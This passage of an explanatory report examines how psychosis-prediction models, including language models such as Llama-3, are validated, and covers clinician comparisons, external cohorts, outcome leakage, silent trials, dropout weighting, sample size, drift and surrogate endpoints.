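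Munich supplied 10 of the 26 transitions, Milan, Basel and Birmingham supplied two each, and Udine supplied none. The model therefore had only 16 transitions to learn from when Munich was the test site, and its sensitivity couldn't be measured at Udine. For this reason the published figures pool the sites, so they can't show whether the model works equally well everywhere.

These are the results for the 246 patients in the main analysis, who had follow-up data at 18 months or later. The last row is a crude rule added for comparison, calculated from the group sizes.

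| Predictor | Transitions caught (of 26) | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 16 | 33 | 73.2% |
| Model using clinical and cognitive data | 22 | 73 | 75.7% |
| The same plus genetic data and brain scans | 21 | 33 | 82.9% |
| Workflow that also uses clinicians' answers | 22 | 28 | 85.9% |
| Flag everyone at clinical high risk | 23 | 103 | 70.8% |

The clinicians' sensitivity was 61.5% and their specificity 84.9%, compared with a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 87.3% for the workflow. The workflow starts with the clinical and cognitive data, then adds the clinician's answer, a genetic risk score and a brain scan, in that order. Patients can stop before the brain scan, and only 41% needed every assessment.

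The clinical and cognitive model may have caught more transitions than the clinicians because the clinicians faced a stricter question. A doctor who thought that a patient had a 30% risk should have answered no, because transition wasn't "likely". The model flagged 95 people, while the clinicians flagged 49. The stricter question can't explain the workflow's advantage, because the workflow flagged only 50 people and still caught six more transitions than the clinicians did.

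With only 26 transitions, the six-patient difference could be luck. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 43% to 78% for the clinicians and from about 66% to 94% for the workflow. Because both judged the same patients, the right comparison is a paired test, which counts only the patients whom one caught and the other missed, rather than a check of whether the intervals overlap. If the workflow caught everyone the clinicians did and six more, the split is 6 to 0, and two equally good predictors would produce a split at least that lopsided about 3% of the time. If the clinicians caught all four of the patients whom the workflow missed, the split is 10 to 4, and equally good predictors would produce one at least that lopsided about 18% of the time. The true split is probably nearer the first case, since the workflow could use the clinicians' answers.

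Koutsouleris and colleagues report a far more decisive result from a different test, which compared balanced accuracy across the rounds of cross-validation. But those rounds all use the same 26 transitions, so the test poorly predicts how the workflow would perform with a different 26.

The mix of patients also inflates the clinical and cognitive model's score. Of the 167 patients with depression, only three became psychotic, compared with 23 of the 167 at clinical high risk. A model can therefore score well by telling the two groups apart, which a clinic has already done by the time it makes the diagnosis. The crude rule in the table only separates the two groups, and it gets within five points of the clinical and cognitive model. For a high-risk patient, the relevant score is the one from the high-risk group, where the clinical and cognitive model's balanced accuracy was only 63.3% and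 the brain-scan model's was 70.8%. Including patients with depression in training did help, because models trained without them were less accurate in the high-risk group.

The researchers had set aside the other 88 patients, whose follow-up ended sooner. None of these patients had transitioned, so the researchers could use them to test only specificity, which was 87.2% for the clinicians and 84.1% for the workflow. When the researchers retrained the workflow on all 334 patients, its PPV was 34%, compared with 44% in the main analysis. All the known transitions were among the 246 patients in the main analysis, so psychosis looked more common there than in the whole study.

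### Psychosis models in other cohorts

The full workflow has had no external test, because the outside studies did not collect all the data it needs. Koutsouleris and colleagues tested a simpler version, which combines clinical data with brain scans, on a Zurich study called ZInEP, which had 146 patients at clinical high risk, 16 of whom became psychotic. Balanced accuracy was 83.4% in PRONIA and 71.3% in ZInEP, and positive predictive value fell from 32.8% to 22.2%.

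The fall in PPV understates the decline in performance, because transition was more common in Zurich (11%, against 8% in PRONIA), which should have raised PPV. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, PPV would have been about 42%. It fell mainly because specificity dropped from 86% to 68%. Sensitivity went from 81% to 75%, but with 16 transitions, the 95% interval for the Zurich estimate runs from about 51% to 90%.

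Still, much of the drop in accuracy may be the result of a harder group of patients rather than the move to Zurich. Everyone in ZInEP was at clinical high risk, so the group lacked the easier cases with depression. The clinical model on its own, which Koutsouleris and colleagues had cut from 141 variables to seven for this test, had a balanced accuracy of 65.3% in Zurich, no worse than the 63.3% that the full version achieved among PRONIA's own high-risk patients. The brain-scan model's accuracy was about three points lower in Zurich than in that PRONIA group.

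The published table almost certainly swaps two counts in the seven-variable model's Zurich row. It lists 74 true negatives and 56 false positives, but the specificity, PPV and negative predictive value printed in the same row all fit 56 true negatives and 74 false positives. The counts as printed would give the model a specificity of 57% and a balanced accuracy of 72.2%. It would then beat the combined model, and the brain scans would have added nothing. On the corrected figures, adding brain scans cut false alarms from 74 to 42 but raised missed transitions from two to four.

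PPV was also higher where the rate of transition was higher in two other cohorts. In a Basel study of 37 patients, 43% of whom became psychotic, the brain-scan model had a PPV of 60%. In a study of 462 children and adolescents, where the rate was 2.8%, the seven-variable model had a PPV of 5.8%. The two models had almost the same balanced accuracy, at 68.5% and 70.4%.

Researchers have tested another model, the NAPLS-2 risk calculator, in more places. It comes from the North American Prodrome Longitudinal Study and uses information that a clinic can collect in one visit, including suspiciousness, processing speed, verbal memory, social functioning and age. According to *Recent Updates on Predicting Conversion in Youth at Clinical High Risk*, its concordance index in the original sample was 0.71. (This index is a version of the AUC that takes account of when people fall ill.) The results elsewhere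 vary widely:

- *Progression from being at-risk to psychosis*, a review, reports an AUC of 0.79 from an outside test, which is better than the original result.
- Zhang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Validating the Predictive Accuracy of the NAPLS-2 Psychosis Risk Calculator*, found an AUC of 0.631 in Shanghai. They had recruited 300 people but could use only the 199 with at least a year of follow-up, and they entered six predictors where the original has eight. The AUC rose to 0.754 when they also counted poor clinical outcomes, but that is a different prediction.
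- Koutsouleris, Worthington and Dwyer (2021) applied it to PRONIA's patients. As they report in *Toward generalizable and transdiagnostic tools for psychosis prediction*, its balanced accuracy among those at clinical high risk was 67%, with a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 60%.

The researchers got the PRONIA result after calibrating the calculator to allow for differences between the samples. A clinic would need outcomes from its own patients to calibrate it the same way.

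Performance fell most for a model trained on NAPLS-3, the next phase of the same North American project. The model had correctly classified about 90% of people in NAPLS-3. *Predicting conversion to psychosis using machine learning* (Smucny, Cannon and colleagues, 2025) then tested it on 596 people from NAPLS-2. Sensitivity dropped from 79% to 41%, PPV from 92% to 28% and AUC from 0.96 to 0.69. The two phases used mostly the same measures on people of similar ages, so the model should have transferred easily. Smucny and colleagues suspect overfitting, but they also found that the two groups differed on most of the predictors.

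The results of these tests are less discouraging than those of Chekroud and colleagues. Psychosis models usually keep some of their accuracy in a new cohort, with AUCs mostly between 0.63 and 0.79. None comes close to the figures above 0.9 sometimes found in the study where a model was developed. Accuracy can fall similarly when a model is used on later patients, which is one reason to keep checking it after it enters use.

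### Models that did not beat psychiatrists

PRONIA's clinicians met their patients, whereas *Prognostic predictions in psychosis* (van Dee, Kia and colleagues, 2025) followed the frozen-record procedure more literally by giving participants written baseline information. In this preregistered study, whose plan the researchers had filed in advance, 12 psychiatrists and 12 trainees each judged 22 cases, drawn from 66 people with a first episode of psychosis. They estimated each patient's chance of symptom remission and of a return to good everyday functioning at ten weeks. They then saw a neural network's predictions from the same information and could revise their own.

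For symptoms, the psychiatrists were right 52% of the time and the model 50%. Both had a Brier score of 0.28, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering "50%" for everyone. For functioning, the psychiatrists were right 72% of the time and the model 79%, but the difference was not statistically significant. (The paper's abstract swaps these two figures.) Balanced accuracy for functioning was almost equal, at 65% and 66%. Few patients regained good functioning, only one of 22 in one group, so predicting a poor outcome for everyone would have given high plain accuracy.

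Seeing the model's answers didn't help. The psychiatrists changed about a quarter of their predictions, and roughly as many changes were for the worse as for the better.

Van Dee and colleagues see some promise in the cases that psychiatrists found hardest, where the model was more accurate than they were. This is weak evidence because the difference narrowly missed significance and because the definition of a hard case limited how well the psychiatrists could do. A case counted as hard if at most three of eight psychiatrists got it right, so their accuracy on these cases could not exceed 38%, which is below the 50% expected from flipping a coin.

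The task was also odd because the psychiatrists were judging first-day records of patients selected for what happened a month later. The records came from a drug trial in which people whose symptoms remitted within four weeks left the study. Those whose symptoms didn't remit could continue for another six weeks, and the 66 patients came from this group. This excluded the quick recoveries, which may have been easier to predict. The model had at least one advantage, since it had trained on other patients from the same trial.

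Van Dee's result conflicts less with PRONIA's than it first appears to. The Dutch model used clinical records and questionnaires, but no genetic data or scans. PRONIA's clinical and cognitive model did not significantly outperform clinicians either; only the models that combined several kinds of data did. The two studies also used different outcomes, and PRONIA's clinicians had spent hours assessing the people they judged.

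A language model can attempt the same task without training on patients' outcomes. *Functional Outcome Prediction in Young Adults With Mental Health Symptoms* (2026) tested Llama-3, a general-purpose model from Meta, on 357 people aged 18 to 35, most of them with depression, anxiety or attention-deficit disorder. A program turned each person's questionnaire answers into a written note, and Llama-3 predicted from it whether the person would be functioning poorly one or two years later. Its balanced accuracy was 72.6%, slightly better than the 69.2% of a conventional model trained on the data.

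But a conventional model given only the person's current functioning score reached 70.2%, so most of the skill came from predicting that people who were struggling would continue to struggle. In an outside sample of 590 people with mood disorders, whose notes contained less information, Llama-3's balanced accuracy fell to 61.2%. None of the models in the study had a positive net benefit, a measure that weighs correct alarms against false ones.

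### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the test patients' outcomes reaches the model before the test. In the crudest form, a frozen record includes material it should have excluded, such as a letter written after the patient was admitted with psychosis. Subtler forms come from the analysis itself.

In the study of Llama-3, information about the test patients' outcomes seems to have leaked into the most accurate model, a simple decision tree with a balanced accuracy of 76.6%. The researchers gave the tree only the questionnaire items that had predicted best in an earlier analysis of the same patients, and then cross-validated it. The choice of items had therefore already drawn on the outcomes of the people in each test group. Koutsouleris and colleagues avoided this when they cut their clinical model to seven variables. They chose the variables using the 246 patients in the main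 analysis, and reported the shortened model's accuracy only for other people.

The original NAPLS-3 result also looks suspicious. A sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 96% produce a PPV of 92% only if about 37% of the people tested became psychotic, and the published results for the seven other algorithms imply about the same rate. In Smucny and colleagues' NAPLS-3 data, the rate was 10%. The original test may have left out many of the people who stayed well, or it may have included artificial patients. To balance their training data in the later study, Smucny and colleagues used a method that creates extra converters by blending the records of real ones. If the earlier study did this before it separated training from test patients, some test patients would have been near-copies of people the model had already seen, which could explain the AUC of 0.96. Whatever the explanation, the PPV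 of 92% could not have applied to a clinic, because at a transition rate of 10% the same sensitivity and specificity give a PPV of about 70%.

Language models add a new difficulty, because a patient's outcome may be in their training data even if the patient's file is frozen. The woman whose pancreatitis cleared up on ivacaftor is the subject of a case report, so a model trained on that report might "predict" her recovery from memory. Whole datasets can end up in training data too. For instance, researchers can download the NAPLS-3 data from a US National Institutes of Health archive, though there is no evidence that any language model has trained on them.

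Most research on this problem concerns forecasts of world events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways that backtesting, which means testing a forecaster on events that have already happened, goes wrong. The published cutoff date for a model's training data is only approximate. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the correct date of a November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping once the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, though it may have guessed, since the press had already discussed a possible visit. Search tools can also reveal what happened later. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only later. Many test questions come from forecasting websites, so a model that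 appears to match human forecasters may have copied their forecasts.

The choice of questions can reveal the answer even when the model has seen nothing about the outcome. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster who knows the question is being scored in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark and at least 10% in another. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of scoring.

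The same flaw can arise with patients. A three-year prognosis test might include anyone whose outcome is already known. Someone assessed 12 months ago would then be included only if she had become psychotic, because nobody can yet confirm that she stayed well for three years. A model could predict psychosis for every patient with recent dates in the notes and always be right. Including only people who entered care at least three years ago, whatever happened to them, fixes this.

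A common check for memorised outcomes is to compare a model's accuracy on events before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier ones, it may have memorised them. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an answer. Four still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, probably because a model's training data is more relevant to the period just after its cutoff than to later months.

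They also prove that no amount of scoring can separate leakage from legitimate knowledge. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.10 on events before its cutoff. Without leakage, it might have scored 0.10, 0.15 or 0.30. The recorded forecasts and outcomes would be the same in each case, so collecting more of them can't show which is true.

A small amount of leakage can do a lot of damage. Zhang and Stadie model it as a pull on the honest forecast towards the true outcome. If w is the strength of the pull, from 0 for none to 1 for complete memorisation, the remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error. The Brier score squares the error, so

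improvement due to leakage = honest Brier score × w(2 − w)

If a model with no memory of the outcome would have given a 20% risk of psychosis to a patient who became psychotic, its Brier score would be 0.8² = 0.64. A faint memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, lowers the score to 0.4² = 0.16, which is three quarters of the possible improvement. The formula also implies that leakage matters most for surprising outcomes, where an overseer would most like to know whether the model has real skill.

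Measuring leakage requires something from outside the test, and Zhang and Stadie offer two options. Researchers can look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memorised answers stop abruptly. They can also use a second model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes but whose knowledge becomes outdated in the same way. Suppose the suspect model's Brier score worsens from 0.12 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the clean model's worsens from 0.18 to 0.21 on the same kinds of question. The clean model's change of 0.03 is due to outdated knowledge, so leakage accounts for the other 0.05 of the suspect model's change, and the suspect model's corrected score for the earlier period is 0.17.

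Zhang and Stadie tested both methods on pairs of models, after deliberately training one model in each pair on leaked answers. The methods detected leakage in that model and none in the other. Among leading commercial and open models, they found one clear case of leakage at the cutoff. The simple before-and-after check had suggested leakage in five other models, but the two better methods found no significant leakage in them at the dates tested, though they could have missed a small amount.

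Few hospitals could run such an analysis, because it needs many dated cases on both sides of a cutoff. A simpler option is to test a language model, with web search switched off, on patients whose outcomes became known after its release. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model whose weights don't change cannot have trained on anything that happened after that date. For a three-year prognosis, though, such a test would at first include few transitions to psychosis. Patients who reach the three-year mark soon after the release entered care about three years earlier, and most of those who became psychotic within that time will have done so before the release.

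## Following new predictions until the outcome arrives

A model cannot have learned an outcome that hasn't happened yet, so researchers can avoid most of the problems with past records by having a model predict outcomes for today's patients, storing the predictions and waiting for the outcomes.

The researchers first fix everything that can change the predictions, including the trained model, the software that prepares the data, the threshold for raising an alarm and, with a language model, the exact wording of the prompt. They then register a dated analysis plan that states the outcome, the scoring dates, the measures of accuracy and how the analysis will handle patients who drop out. When a new patient arrives, the model makes a prediction from that day's record, and a time-stamped log stores the prediction where the patient's clinicians can't see it. This is called a silent run, or silent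 trial. The researchers follow every patient, including those the model rated as safe, and score the logged predictions on the dates in the plan.

The treating clinicians shouldn't see the predictions. A clinician who sees a stated risk of 60% may treat the patient sooner, which could prevent the psychosis the model predicted. The clinician may also be quicker to record a borderline symptom as a transition to psychosis, which would make the model look right. Whoever assesses the outcomes could be biased in this second way too, so they shouldn't see the predictions either.

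A silent run rules out leakage, because the log stores the predictions before the outcomes exist. The researchers also can't select patients by what happened to them later, or switch to a more flattering definition of the outcome without departing from their own plan. And the model has to work with data as the clinic produces it.

That last test can be the hardest to pass. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which infants will need surgery for a blockage. On a random fifth of the original data, its AUC was 0.90. The team then ran it silently on 150 patients between August and December 2020. Its AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and at the chosen threshold it flagged every kidney.

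The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the blockage on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs before the model read them raised the AUC to 0.85. That figure came from the same patients the team had used to find the fault, so it was not an independent test. The team then retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial with 202 patients, where the AUC was 0.91. No test on the original files could have exposed the problem, because they were all in the same format.

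*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025, which differed widely in terminology and rationale, and no formal guidelines for conducting them. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, calls this lack of guidance concerning. Because the trials vary so much, an overseer who hears that a model has passed one should ask which outcome the researchers scored. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials that measure an earlier outcome correlated with the one of interest. This shortens the wait, but the result is only as good as that correlation.

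### Patients who drop out

A long wait also gives patients time to disappear. Censoring is the loss of sight of a person before the outcome has either happened or been ruled out. It does little harm if the people who leave are like the people who stay, but often they are not. Suppose a clinic enrols 200 people at clinical high risk, half of whom are functioning poorly at the start:

| Functioning at the start | Enrolled | Transitions | Still in contact | Transitions among those in contact |
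|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 100 | 30 | 50 | 15 |
| Better | 100 | 10 | 90 | 9 |
| All | 200 | 40 | 140 | 24 |

The true transition rate is 20% (40 of 200 people), but the researchers see 24 transitions among the 140 people still in contact, or 17%. The dropout distorts the model's measured accuracy even more. If the model flags everyone who is functioning poorly, its true sensitivity is 75% (30 of 40) and its true specificity is 56% (90 of 160). Among the people still in contact, its sensitivity is 63% (15 of 24) and its specificity is 70% (81 of 116).

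The standard remedy is to weight each person still in contact by the inverse of their chance of staying in contact. Researchers can estimate that chance from the baseline data, which they have for everyone. Half of the poorly functioning group stayed, so each of them counts as 1/0.5 = 2 people. In the other group, 90% stayed, so each counts as 1/0.9 = 1.11 people. The weighted number of transitions is

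15 × 2 + 9 × 1.11 = 40

out of a weighted total of 200 people, which gives the true rate of 20%. The same weights restore the true sensitivity and specificity.

Weighting works only if people with the same baseline data are equally likely to drop out whether or not they become psychotic. Suppose psychosis itself makes people lose touch, so that only 10 of the 30 poorly functioning people who transition stay in contact, along with 40 of the 70 who do not transition. Half of the group is still in contact, so the weight is still 2, but the estimate falls to 30 transitions, or 15%, and the researchers could not detect the error from their data.

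Other records can supply some of the missing outcomes. The Australian researchers who assembled the UHR 1000+ cohort, a large group of high-risk patients, searched state mental health records when they had no interview data on a patient's outcome. Without such records, researchers can at least report the lowest and highest rates that are possible given the missing data. In the meta-analysis by Raballo, Preti and Poletti, the rate of transition to psychosis is 19% if nobody who dropped out became psychotic, and would be 41% if they all did.

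Tracing people years later brings the same difficulty. *Predictors and Moderators of Long-Term Outcome of Persons at Clinical High Risk* describes a North American effort to trace past participants, and its preliminary results covered only 23% of them. Of those who had met the high-risk criteria, 60% still had symptoms. The other 77% could be doing worse, since people with settled lives may be easier to find, or better, since people still in treatment may also be easier to find.

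### How many patients a test needs

A common rule is that a validation study should include at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without it. The rule comes from *Substantial effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies of predictive logistic regression models* (Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2005), which simulated validation studies of different sizes and found that smaller studies often failed to detect that a model had become less accurate.

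Bonnett and colleagues give a 12-month transition rate of 18%. At that rate, a study needs about 560 patients (100/0.18) to observe 100 transitions. If a quarter of patients drop out, it has to enrol about 740. Bonnett and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found a rate of 14%, which would raise the enrolment to about 950 with the same dropout.

Even 100 transitions leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model's true AUC is 0.70, a study with 100 transitions among 560 patients has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.06. The margin for the calibration slope, which should be 1, is about ±0.3. With a study of this size, researchers could identify a useless model but not tell which of two decent ones is better.

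Newer methods calculate the sample size instead of using the fixed rule. In the method Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021) describe in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model with a binary outcome*, researchers decide how precisely they want to estimate each measure, calculate the number of patients needed for each, and use the largest number. Calibration often requires the most patients. For the model with an AUC of 0.70, estimating the calibration slope to within 0.2 would take roughly 1,400 patients and 250 transitions.

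Few psychosis studies come close. PSYSCAN followed 238 people at clinical high risk for up to two years at 12 sites in Europe, Australia, Asia and the Americas. Its aim was to improve prediction by combining clinical data with brain scans, cognitive tests and blood markers. Tognin, Vieira and colleagues report in *PSYSCAN multi-centre study* that 25 of the 238 (10.5%) became psychotic. A model that identified 20 of those 25 would have a sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% interval from about 61% to 91%.

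The Accelerating Medicines Partnership Schizophrenia programme (AMP SCZ) should be large enough. It is a partnership of the US National Institute of Mental Health, drug companies and non-profit organisations. According to Psychiatric News' *Session Spotlight* (2025), it finished enrolling in January 2025 with 2,109 people at clinical high risk and 650 healthy controls, and will follow them for two years. Carrie Bearden, one of its lead researchers, puts the usual transition rate at 15% to 25%, which would mean 316 to 527 transitions before dropout. PSYSCAN's lower rate would still produce about 220.

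The study's main results are not due until 2027. The last people to enrol reach the two-year mark in January, and the registry entry, as copied by Syfrah (2023) and updated in October 2025, lists April 30 as the expected date of the final visit. Early papers have used the data for other questions. *External validation and refinement of the Psychosis Polyrisk Score* tests a score based on factors such as age, childhood trauma and cannabis use. It tests whether the score can distinguish 1,642 high-risk participants from 519 controls at entry, which a clinical interview had already done, not whether it can predict who will later become psychotic. Another early analysis, described by Michigan State University, found that declining functioning and negative symptoms, such as loss of motivation, seem to develop well before anyone identifies a person as high-risk.

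AMP SCZ won't automatically provide a forward test. Wannan, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Medicines Partnership® Schizophrenia (AMP® SCZ)*, describe its purpose as developing prediction algorithms, and an algorithm fitted to these outcomes would still need testing on other people. But the programme has already released baseline data to researchers, so anyone with a finished model could use that data to file predictions now and score them in 2027. Many of the transitions have already happened, so the developer would have to show that the model had no access to them.

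### Drift

By the time a forward test ends, new patients may differ from those in the test, who entered care years earlier. A model's loss of accuracy as patients change is called drift. *Development and temporal validation of a clinical prediction model* (Hartmann, Dwyer and colleagues, 2024) measured drift in the UHR 1000+ cohort, which combines 14 studies led from Melbourne. Of 1,245 people recruited between 1995 and 2020, 220 (17.7%) developed psychosis. Hartmann and colleagues used symptoms, their duration and patients' functioning to build two models, one on patients recruited up to 2007 and the other on patients recruited up to 2016. They tested both on Melbourne patients from 2017–2020, using the concordance index, which can be read like an AUC.

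| Model built on | Concordance index, original period | Concordance index, 2017–2020 | Calibration slope, original period | Calibration slope, 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2007 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| 1995–2016 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

The calibration slope fell by 35.4% for the older model and 20.2% for the newer one. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme. When the newer model gave later patients a 30% risk of psychosis, about 25% of them became psychotic.

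The most likely reason is that the patients changed. The transition rate was 22% among people recruited up to 2016 and 11% among those recruited later. Over time, the studies recruited more people from headspace, a general mental health service for young people, and fewer from a specialist clinic. The real decline is smaller than the difference between these raw rates, though, because some early studies followed people for up to 15 years and the later ones for only one or two.

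The size of the drift is less certain than the published figures suggest. The studies still recruiting in 2017 or later contain only 49 transitions in total, so the test had at most half of what the 100-event rule requires. The published 95% interval for the newer model's slope, 0.72 to 0.75, seems to reflect only the uncertainty from filling in missing data. With so few transitions, the true margin of error is probably about 0.4 either way, so chance could account for much of the fall in slope. The older model's average error is harder to dismiss, because that model overestimated the overall risk by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the newer one.

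OASIS1000, a study of 1,000 patients at a clinic in south London between 2001 and 2024, predicts whichever comes first of transition to psychosis, antipsychotic treatment at a dose suitable for a first episode, psychiatric admission or suicide. The estimated risk of at least one of these events within two years was 25%, compared with 19% for psychosis alone. A forward test would need about 390 patients to collect 100 events in two years using the broader outcome, instead of about 520 using psychosis alone. But admission and prescribing depend on local habits as well as on illness, so a model that predicts them may work less well at another clinic.

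By 14 to 18 years, the estimated risk was 64% for the broader outcome and 46% for psychosis, but censoring probably inflates both figures. Follow-up ended at each patient's last entry in the health records, after 2.3 years on average, and the calculation assumes that people who leave the records face the same future risk as those who remain. But patients who recover may never return, so over time the people still under observation are increasingly those who came back because they were unwell. By eight years, 26% of the patients used for the model had a recorded poor outcome, while the estimated risk was 42.5%. The true risk is probably between the two, since the 26% is a share of all these patients, including many who had joined too recently to be followed for eight years.

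The OASIS1000 researchers grouped the patients into five referral periods and tested the model on each. Its concordance index ranged from 0.63 to 0.73, with no decline over time. But it underestimated the overall risk for patients referred in 2001–2007 and overestimated it for those referred in 2020–2024. This agrees with the Melbourne result that a model can keep ranking patients about as well as before while its predicted risks become too high.

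Researchers can correct drift by updating the model. Hartmann, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of doing this in *Dynamic Updating of Psychosis Prediction Models in Individuals at Ultra-High Risk*, using a model that predicted psychosis within a year for 780 people from the UHR 1000+ cohort. Recalibration adjusted the model every year, refitting estimated it again from scratch as data accumulated, and a Bayesian method gradually revised the earlier estimates as new outcomes arrived. All three did better than the original model, which was poorly calibrated throughout. The Bayesian method did best, with a calibration slope of 1.12, but the 95% interval ran from 0.46 to 1.87. The simplest form of recalibration changes only the model's intercept, which raises or lowers everyone's predicted risk together. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*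 notes that this takes little data and leaves the ranking of patients unchanged.

Updating a model cannot remove the delay, because updating depends on outcomes too. If a clinic recalibrates a model of two-year outcomes in January 2027, it can use complete outcomes only from patients who arrived by January 2025. Each update also changes the model, so a forward test must fix the updating rule in advance, and its result applies to the model and the rule together. Hospitals may not do this systematically. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in clinical use, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

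### Models replaced before the outcome arrives

Companies release new general-purpose AI models much faster than patients' outcomes arrive. Suppose a company releases a model every month, and a clinic enrols all its patients in a silent run of one model on the day it comes out. By the time the two-year outcomes arrive, the company will have released about 24 more. Enrolment also takes time. AMP SCZ began in 2022 and, even with 42 sites, took until January 2025 to recruit its participants.

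The result might still be useful if the clinic could keep using the version it tested. It can do that with a model whose weights it has downloaded, such as Llama-3, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it. Specialised tools last longer. Researchers have tested the NAPLS-2 calculator in several countries over several years, and its formula stayed the same unless they chose to adjust it. Delayed validation is therefore better suited to small, stable models than to the latest language model.

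An overseer can learn only a little about a new version of a model from evidence about the previous one. The new version may have a higher AUC overall but miss patients whom its predecessor caught. The kidney model failed after a change of file format, even though the model itself had not changed, so assuming that a new model will behave like the old one would be unwise.

A partial remedy is to store each patient's baseline record unchanged, including the raw scans and recordings, and run every new model on it. When the outcomes arrive, researchers can score all the models at once, including those released the week before. This requires only one follow-up period, and comparisons between models are fairer because they are all tested on the same patients.

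The remedy works best for models that make their predictions early. In OASIS1000, the estimated risk of psychosis was 13.5% at one year and 19.2% at two, so about 70% of the two-year transitions happened in the first year. If a model joins after a year, most of the events it is meant to predict have already been recorded. A model released after the study ends might have trained on the results. This is a real possibility with AMP SCZ, whose organisers plan to make its data widely available to researchers. To prevent this, the researchers could keep some participants' outcomes out of the public archive and run new models on those participants' records inside a secure system. That is difficult if the model runs only on its developer's servers.

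Testing many models on the same patients also favours lucky ones. Suppose 20 models all have a true AUC of 0.70, and researchers test them on the same 560 patients, 100 of whom became psychotic. If the models' errors were unrelated, the best of the 20 would score about 0.76 by chance. In practice, the inflation in the top score would be smaller, because models tend to make similar mistakes, but it would grow as more models were tried. Researchers can guard against it by choosing the best model on one group of patients and reporting its score on another.

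Stored records also contain only what was collected at the original assessment. A new model may need a measurement that nobody took in 2023, and a language model that interviews patients can't ask its own questions if it has only their records. The records become less representative of new patients over time, so a model that does well on people who enrolled between 2022 and 2025 may still overestimate risk in 2028. A clinic could reduce this problem by enrolling some new patients every year. After the first two years, a new group would reach its two-year outcomes annually, and the clinic could use those outcomes to check the current model and any successors whose predictions were recorded before the outcomes were known.

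## Early measurements that stand in for late outcomes

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that researchers use in place of a later outcome. A clinic might judge a model, or a treatment the model recommended, by patients' symptoms after six months instead of waiting three years to see who becomes psychotic. Even transition to psychosis is partly a stand-in, since OASIS1000 also counted outcomes such as psychiatric admission and suicide.

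An early measurement needs more than a strong correlation with the final outcome to serve as a surrogate. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition, that once the surrogate is known, also knowing whether a patient was treated must not help predict the final outcome. Among patients whose symptoms have faded at six months, treated and untreated patients must face the same risk of psychosis, and the same must hold among patients whose symptoms have persisted.

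A hypothetical trial shows what can go wrong. It randomly assigns 100 patients to a drug and 100 to no treatment, then follows them for three years.

| Group | Symptoms at six months | Patients | Became psychotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Faded | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| Untreated | Persisted | 60 | 18 (30%) |
| Drug | Faded | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| Drug | Persisted | 40 | 16 (40%) |

Symptoms at six months predict psychosis well. Across both groups, 16% of the patients whose symptoms faded became psychotic, against 34% of the others. The drug also makes symptoms fade more often. A researcher who stopped at six months and applied the untreated patients' risks (10% if symptoms faded, 30% if they didn't) to the drug group would expect 60 × 10% + 40 × 30% = 18 transitions to psychosis, four fewer than the 22 in the untreated group. The drug group actually had 28, so the drug improved symptoms but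 led to more psychosis, a reversal statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Perhaps the drug reduces patients' suspicions but does some other harm that a symptom scale doesn't measure.

Prentice's condition can fail even if the treatment has no such hidden effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that the condition also requires that the surrogate and the outcome share no unmeasured cause. Suppose that half of 100 untreated patients have supportive families. In this half, symptoms fade in 80% of patients and 10% become psychotic. In the other half, symptoms fade in 20% and 30% become psychotic. Suppose also that fading symptoms do nothing by themselves to prevent psychosis. The clinic would still find that 14% of patients whose symptoms fade become psychotic, compared with 26% of the rest. If a drug then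 cleared everyone's symptoms, the surrogate would imply a risk of 14%, but the true risk would stay at 20%, because the drug doesn't change anyone's family support.

### The surrogate index

The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining many early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome, which they call a surrogate index. Researchers start with old data that include both the early measurements and the outcome, and fit a model that predicts one from the other. They then apply this model to people in a new trial as soon as the early measurements are in. The estimated effect of the treatment is

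average index among treated patients − average index among untreated patients

In the invented drug trial, an index based on symptoms alone would be 10% for patients whose symptoms faded and 30% for the others. The estimated effect would then be 18% − 22% = −4 points, which is still wrong. But an index that also included sleep, cognition and social functioning at six months might detect the harm that the symptom scale missed. Prentice's condition becomes more plausible as the early measurements capture more of a treatment's effects.

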